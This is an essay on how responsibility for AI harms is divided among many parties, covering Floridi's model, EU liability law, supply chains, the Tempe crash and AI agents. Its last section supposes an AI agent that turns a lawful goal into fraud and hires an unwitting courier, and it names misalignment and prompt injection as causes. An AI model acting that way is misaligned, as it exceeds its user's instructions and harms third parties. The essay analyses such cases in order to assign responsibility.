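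The court had decided differently in a 1931 case about moored boats. At most three boats were allowed to moor side by side on the river Merwede, and a fourth tied up next to three others. The violation required all four boats, but the court held only the fourth responsible, because the other three would have found it much harder to end the violation. In 1998, Lambèr Royakkers, who later co-wrote the 2015 book with van de Poel, formalised both cases in a logic of duties and actions.

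Floridi uses the cases to show that assigning this kind of responsibility takes judgement and that courts already do it. But the courts decided both cases by how easily each party could put things right, which is not part of his five steps.

The ten employers resemble the cyclists only loosely. A cyclist can see the other two and can end the violation by braking, while a manager cannot see what other companies use, may have a contract to serve out, and cannot end the harm alone.

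The boat case is not an exact match either, because no employer corresponds to the fourth boat. The eighth employer to buy the tool completes the harm in a sense, but it could not have known it was the eighth, and switching is no easier for it than for the first. If we keep the court's reason and ignore the order of arrival, responsibility falls mainly on the vendor, which has the customer list and could vary the tool for all ten employers at once. This might cost the vendor money or make some versions less accurate, but no employer could do as much alone.

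Floridi's account allows this answer. He suggests passing responsibility back in proportion to each agent's ability to avoid the outcome. His example is two cyclists, chained together and on their way to a locksmith, when a third rides up beside them. By this measure, the vendor's executive has the most responsibility, the managers have some, and a recruiter who has to use whatever tool the company bought has very little. Thompson's criteria gave nearly the same ranking. The default still matters because it shifts the burden of proof. The applicants would not have to prove what the executive knew, and the executive would have to justify any reduction in responsibility.

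### Unfair, unrealistic or too cautious

Floridi partly agrees with the obvious objection that the rule is unfair to people who did nothing wrong. He says that in some tragic cases people find themselves responsible for things they could not have prevented, and he cites Honoré's view that we answer for the outcomes of our actions even when they are bad luck. In other cases, he thinks advance notice at least partly makes up for the missing intention. Cyclists, for example, know the rule before they set out. But notice helps only those who can act on it, and Floridi concedes in a note that a successful executive can challenge a boss or resign more easily than a young employee can.

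Floridi also defends the mechanism as realistic, since we already use a crude version of it when we blame chief executives and prime ministers for mistakes they knew nothing about. That precedent is awkward because it is the hierarchical model that Thompson rejects, though Floridi's version would at least hold people lower down responsible too. He expects that the more people have to answer for an outcome, the more likely some of them are to call for caution. But someone who shares responsibility with thousands of others may leave it to them to speak up, and Floridi offers no evidence about which effect is stronger.

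Where the mechanism does make people careful, it may do so unevenly. Some cyclists might never ride in pairs, and a reckless third cyclist could force a prudent one out of a pair. Floridi would still hold people individually responsible for recklessness, use incentives to even out the burden, and rely on social pressure, as when the original pair complain to the third cyclist about the fine. Social pressure would probably be weak among ten rival employers who don't know they share a tool.

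General caution could also stifle innovation. If grazing one sheep on a common made a herder fully responsible for ruining it, nobody would graze there and the grass would go to waste. Floridi suggests incentives for taking reasonable risks, such as insurance. An insurer that covered several of the ten employers would have a reason to find out which tools they shared, although insured employers would have less reason to ask.

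### Applying the model to AI

Taddeo and Floridi (2018) apply the model to AI in the journal *Science*, and mention recruitment as one of AI's uses. They write that the effects of AI often result from countless interactions among designers, developers, users, software and hardware. Faultless responsibility distributes moral responsibility among designers, regulators and users, which nudges them all to behave responsibly. Taddeo and Floridi also call for human oversight, methods of explaining and predicting what AI systems do, and assessments of ethical impact from the beginning.

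Taddeo and Floridi's list adds regulators but does not mention deployers separately, though an employer that buys a screening tool presumably counts as a user. A more important change is that they separate responsibility from an agent's ability to control the outcome, as well as from the agent's intentions. If lack of control never mattered, the owners of the first three boats would have been responsible too. Perhaps the short article omits the exceptions to its default rule, but exceptions largely determined the outcomes of the Dutch cases.

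In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh makes the related complaint that distributed responsibility, though a good conceptual solution, leaves open how to distribute responsibility in practice. Investigators may not know what everyone contributed, some parties may be more responsible than others, and some have an interest in misrepresenting their part. One of his examples is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which began posting racist and misogynistic comments in 2016 after Twitter users interacted with it. Other researchers held the designers, the developers and the people who decided to release it mainly responsible. Coeckelbergh finds it unclear why the users should be much less responsible.

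Floridi's default partly answers the worry about misrepresentation, because agents who hide what they did remain fully responsible. But it also favours agents with the best records and lawyers, and a vendor is more likely to have these than a recruiter. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* raises the possibility of giving more weight to a few key actors, perhaps because they had more control. Floridi's proportional version allows such unequal shares, but he gives no method for calculating them.

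The second of the five steps, identifying the network that caused an outcome, is also incomplete because it requires a theory of causation, and Floridi leaves the choice of one to later work. He says in a note that he leans towards treating causes as sufficient conditions, relative to the purpose of the inquiry. Read strictly, this would exclude all ten employers when the harm is eight rejections, since no single rejection is sufficient. A but-for test would include too many people when the harm is ten rejections, because it would count the applicants themselves, who would not have been rejected ten times if they had not applied ten times. They could not claim to be uninvolved, so they would be fully responsible by default until somebody made an exception for them.

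It is also unclear whether the screening model belongs to the network. Floridi requires only that agents regulate their own actions to some extent, interact with their surroundings, and learn by changing the rules they follow. Most humans meet these conditions, and he says some artificial agents do too. A screening model that kept learning from recruiters' decisions might qualify. Floridi mentions the bots that made about 15% of Wikipedia's edits in 2014, but postpones the question of who is responsible for their mistakes.

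Coeckelbergh assumes that the model could not be responsible, because AI systems lack the freedom and consciousness that moral agency requires. In Floridi's scheme, holding the model responsible too would not formally reduce anyone else's responsibility, and engineers could correct it by retraining. But the model could not compensate the applicants, and the vendor could blame it. Taddeo and Floridi avoid this difficulty by counting software among the things that interact but not among those that are responsible.

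### Who pays under EU law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extends liability without fault to software. It replaces a 1985 law on defective products and applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, software includes AI systems that customers reach through the cloud, and the providers of these systems count as manufacturers. An injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not negligence. Legal presumptions give some help in complex cases. Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* gives the example of a chatbot that induces a user to self-harm.

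The manufacturer is liable, and so is the maker of any defective component it built in. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative are liable too. If it has neither, the company that stores and ships the product is liable as well. A distributor is liable only if no such company in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month.

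The European Union's list does not include ordinary users or employers that only use a screening tool. But an employer counts as a manufacturer if it develops a tool for its own use, or substantially modifies one and puts it into service. Injured users can receive less compensation if their own fault contributed to the injury.

When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then pursue the others for their shares. This is the nearest legal equivalent of making each agent maximally responsible, although the victim collects only once. A company also cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party contributed, which rules out one of the most common defences in cases with many hands.

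The directive avoids Floridi's problem with the edge of the network because it lists the liable roles in advance. It is less strict than his default because a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove this defence. How much the defence protects AI companies is uncertain, because the directive's recitals state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm.

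The 200 applicants would probably recover nothing under these rules, even from the vendor. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and according to the recitals neither discrimination nor purely economic loss triggers liability by itself. An applicant whose ten rejections caused a medically recognised psychological illness might have a claim, but would have to persuade a court that wrongly rejecting people makes a tool unsafe. The others would need to rely on different laws, such as anti-discrimination law if the model's mistakes fell on a protected group.

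## 1996 to 2026: Many hands in real AI supply chains

Thompson wrote mainly about government. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate that argument and extend it to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022).

Nissenbaum found many hands at four levels. Companies produce most software, and often no single person there is responsible for every decision about it. Different groups of engineers write different parts, and they also use code from outside. The finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable or incompatible with it. It also runs on hardware, and when a machine fails, engineers may struggle to tell whether the fault is in the code, the hardware or the connection between them.

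The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a classic case, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine. In the 1980s it gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a badly designed interface and weak follow-up of accident reports. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages, most unrelated to safety, that she tended to ignore them. Each failure might have been harmless without the others, and the researchers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any one person.

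Machine learning adds more hands. One person decides what the model should predict, and another may collect the data. Others train many versions and pick the best by a measure they have chosen, and another team monitors the model after release. Many developers also start from a model that a large company has trained, which is itself the work of many hands. Its makers designed it for general use, so when it causes harm in a particular use, it is unclear whether they should have stated its limits or the buyer should have tested it. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless think people can meet the technical challenge of tracing such harms. They also note that developers who involve users in the design can then shift blame onto those users, even the ones who were harmed.

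Developers can also use expected error rates as an excuse. If they expect a skin cancer detector to be right 94% of the time, they can describe any wrong diagnosis as one of the expected 6%. The vendor in the screening example could say the same about its 20% error rate. But these errors were foreseen, and somebody decided that the rate was acceptable and that nobody needed to check the rejections.

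### Beyond the customer list

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, examine accountability when the many hands belong to different companies. Their analysis is conceptual and legal, and does not use a sample of companies. They note that AI products often rely on services that other companies continue to run and can change at any time. A company usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but little beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the accountability horizon. It makes risk assessment difficult because the provider knows how it built the model but not how customers will use it, while customers know how they will use the model but not how it was built.

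In the screening example so far, the vendor has had a complete customer list. Suppose instead that the ten employers buy from five vendors, two employers to each, and that all five tools run on the same general-purpose model, which causes the errors. All ten employers still reject the same 200 people, but no vendor can see more than two of the ten. If one vendor moves its two customers to independent tools, the other eight employers still reject all 200. Like each employer in the earlier version, each vendor can neither see the pattern nor end it alone, so even the vendors' executives have a fairly good excuse. The provider of the underlying model could change it for everyone, but may not know that anyone uses it for hiring.

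Cobbe and colleagues argue that providers structure supply chains partly to avoid accountability. In their standard contracts, providers disclaim responsibility for what happens through their services while reserving the right to change or withdraw them. European data protection law places most duties on the "controller" of personal data and fewer on a "processor", which only follows the controller's instructions. AI providers typically claim to be processors, even when they use customers' data to improve their own products, which probably makes them controllers. The EU's highest court decides which role a provider has from the facts rather than the contract, but somebody has to challenge the provider first. Providers also contract out data labelling to countries where labour is cheaper and the law is weaker.

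The contracts are good evidence that providers want less accountability, since a disclaimer has little other purpose. They are weaker evidence that providers create many hands on purpose, because a disclaimer only divides accountability among companies that are already involved. Outsourcing adds hands, but it also saves money, so a company with no fear of liability might do it too. We don't need to settle the motive to apply Thompson's criteria. A provider that could easily ask what its customers are doing, but chooses not to, cannot use its ignorance as an excuse.

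Cobbe and colleagues discuss a "know your customer" rule, like those banks follow, as one remedy, though it would let a provider see only a step or two further along the supply chain. Unlike Floridi, they do not want to hold every contributor responsible by default, because some suppliers provide supporting services that do not meaningfully affect the outcome.

### "I didn't make the gun"

In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), Widder and Nafus asked people who build AI what they felt responsible for. Their 27 participants included employees of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, four university researchers, and seven contributors to open-source projects. All but one were men, and they came from North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. Widder and Nafus found them through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid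 services and referrals. Most interviews lasted about an hour, and the two researchers discussed their notes on emerging themes every week.

Participants readily agreed that AI could do harm, but tended to think preventing it was somebody else's job. One compared the work to making pipe-production equipment that a customer then used to make gun barrels. An engineer who assembled machine translation demos from existing parts thought final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. But people close to the final use also passed responsibility on. The technical lead at a company selling virtual-reality services to defence clients was glad that programme managers handled the customers, which made it possible to "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

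Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that engineers can work on one without knowing the details of the others. This makes large projects manageable, but their participants divided responsibility in the same way. One had no time allocated for ethics, and nobody senior had asked for it. Some teams had contractors fill in the model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and limitations. Others worried that raising ethical questions with every customer would lose them sales.

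Some participants had more influence than this suggests. A client asked one team to track garment workers' movements, and the team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew. Another team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in a picture, into facial recognition, which identifies whose face it is. Anyone could still have trained a recognition system, but the team did not treat that as a reason to keep those parts.

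A sample of 27 cannot show how common these attitudes are, and the interviews predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The interviews also concern what engineers *feel* responsible for, and an engineer who thinks the client will check for bias may still be negligent if there is good reason to doubt it.

More recent work suggests that the parts of an AI system are less separable than these engineers assumed. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy of conventional ones. A carmaker can often trace a faulty brake to one supplier and buy from another, but a fault in a model may be much harder to isolate. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that some risks arise only when different suppliers' technologies interact, so no single supplier's decision creates them. It proposes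 allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Applying that proposal requires knowing who supplies whom, but *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have documented relatively little of this.

### One death in Tempe

In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added an automated driving system to a Volvo, and a safety driver sat inside to take over in an emergency. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) map who was responsible for what, relying largely on the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

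The software kept changing how it classified the pedestrian. With each change, it lost its information about the pedestrian's path, so the software could not predict a collision in time. The driver was distracted, and Uber had done little to check that its drivers were paying attention, because it underestimated how much people relax when a machine usually works.

| Party | Main findings | Legal outcome |
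|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Was not paying attention | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Uber | Deactivated an automated braking system; assessed risks inadequately; had a weak safety culture; did little to monitor drivers | Prosecutors said in 2019 that it was not criminally liable; it settled the family's civil case without admitting liability |
| State and federal authorities | Provided too little oversight; safety assessments were voluntary | None |
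| Pedestrian | Crossed the road illegally | None |

At least one individual, the driver, was to blame, so this was not a responsibility void under the 2015 definition. It would probably not have been a void even without the driver's lapse, because somebody at Uber decided to deactivate the braking system and somebody decided how closely to monitor drivers. The public documents do not name these people, and Ryan and colleagues call this an example of the problem of many hands. It is an example in Thompson's sense, since the difficulty is finding out who made each decision. His advice to describe outcomes narrowly works well here because deactivating the brakes was a particular decision, whereas the death had many causes.

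Even so, the only criminal conviction was the driver's. Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for an operator who absorbs the blame for a system's failures. The driver had failed at the one task the job required, and so was not merely a scapegoat. But Uber relied on people to stay alert for long periods, which people do badly, and an earlier warning would have given even an inattentive driver more time to react. One person's guilt does not reduce anyone else's, so the driver's plea did not reduce Uber's responsibility. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on the company's civil liability, which Ryan and colleagues consider a missed opportunity.

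Their analysis may be too lenient towards Uber on one point. They hold the company morally responsible for its poor safety culture, but only causally responsible for its inadequate risk assessment, because staff were under pressure to deliver and felt unable to raise safety concerns. This might excuse the staff, but not whoever put them under pressure. By treating Uber as a single actor, they apply the employees' excuse to the company.

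### Is there a gap that sorting cannot close?

The NTSB could point to human failings throughout the Tempe case. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this will not always be possible with machines that learn. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) summarises his argument that manufacturers, who are normally responsible for defects in their products, cannot foresee or control everything a learning machine does. On this argument, society must either ban such machines or accept a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible for what they do.

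Matthias's responsibility gap does not require many hands. It can arise when one programmer builds, trains and uses a learning machine alone and the machine causes harm that nobody could have foreseen.

*Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) denies that the responsibility gap is a separate problem. The argument, first outlined in an extended abstract (Llorca Albareda, 2024), depends on what kind of agent an AI system is. If the system is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, we should understand it through the idea of a responsible collective. If it is a moral agent that cannot bear responsibility, or is not a moral agent at all, the gap reduces to the problem of many hands. AI still brings some new things to be responsible for, such as enormous datasets and training criteria, and it has a greater impact than other technologies because AI systems are so numerous and widespread.

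*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* would treat responsibility for current AI systems as a problem of many hands, because it holds that these systems cannot choose to act otherwise and so are not moral agents. Da Silva notes that philosophers also debate responsibility gaps in governments and companies, which gives some further support to reducing AI responsibility gaps to the problem of many hands.

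But the lone programmer is a counterexample to the reduction. Llorca Albareda could reply that even a programmer working alone uses other people's data and tools. That is true of almost every real system, but it does not answer Matthias, because if none of the contributors could have foreseen the harm, their number does not explain why nobody is to blame.

A better reply to Matthias is that people learn what to expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, and lost control of it when it spread much faster than expected. Worms were so new then that people could debate whether the programmer was negligent, but nobody would accept the excuse of not expecting such a rapid spread today. AI developers often cannot predict which mistake a model will make, but Thompson would require them only to anticipate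 the probable kinds of mistake. Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility*, arguing that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. This is easier to accept for accountability, which requires little control, than for blame.

### When the agent does the hiring

AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, are a harder test for both views. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves nearly every decision to the agent, which might delegate some of the work to other agents. Employers control human agents through incentives, monitoring and sanctions. Kolt doubts that these methods will work as well on software that makes decisions people cannot interpret, at a speed and scale they cannot match.

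Agents can also hire people. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents offer paid tasks to humans. In February 2026 an agent advertised for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona. Some users call the site a scam, but Krook takes it as proof that such a platform is technically possible.

Suppose a user gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent decides to pursue it by fraud and hires a courier to collect the money. The courier does not know about the fraud, the user did not ask for it, and the developer did not predict it. The agent is not a legal person, so a court cannot convict it.

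It is still useful to sort out what each person contributed. Somebody gave the agent a credit card, somebody let it hire people without approval, and the developer chose its safeguards. Krook lists several known reasons why agents depart from their instructions, including errors, misalignment (pursuing aims that people did not intend) and prompt injection, in which an outsider inserts their own instructions. A user or developer who took no precautions against these could be negligent, even if they did not foresee this particular fraud. If an outsider planted the instruction, that person is the main culprit. These versions of the case are mostly problems of many hands, and good records of the agent's instructions and actions would help to resolve them.

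Suppose that the developer tested the agent thoroughly, the user supervised it with reasonable care and no outsider interfered, but it committed the fraud anyway. Nobody is at fault, just as nobody may be at fault when a well-maintained bus skids in a storm. Unlike the skid, however, the fraud was a series of steps towards a goal, and we would blame a human employee who took them. Matthias is right that studying the human contributions more closely will not identify a culprit here. It is uncertain how often such cases will arise, but they should become rarer as developers learn what to test for.

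Krook proposes changing the criminal law. Knowingly bypassing an agent's safeguards would be an offence that requires intent, while developers would be strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. Users and the people whom agents hire would also be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Strict liability is hard to justify for the courier, who has less information and control than anyone else involved. If prosecutors could reach the courier more easily than the developer, the outcome could be the same as in Tempe, where only the person closest to the accident was convicted.
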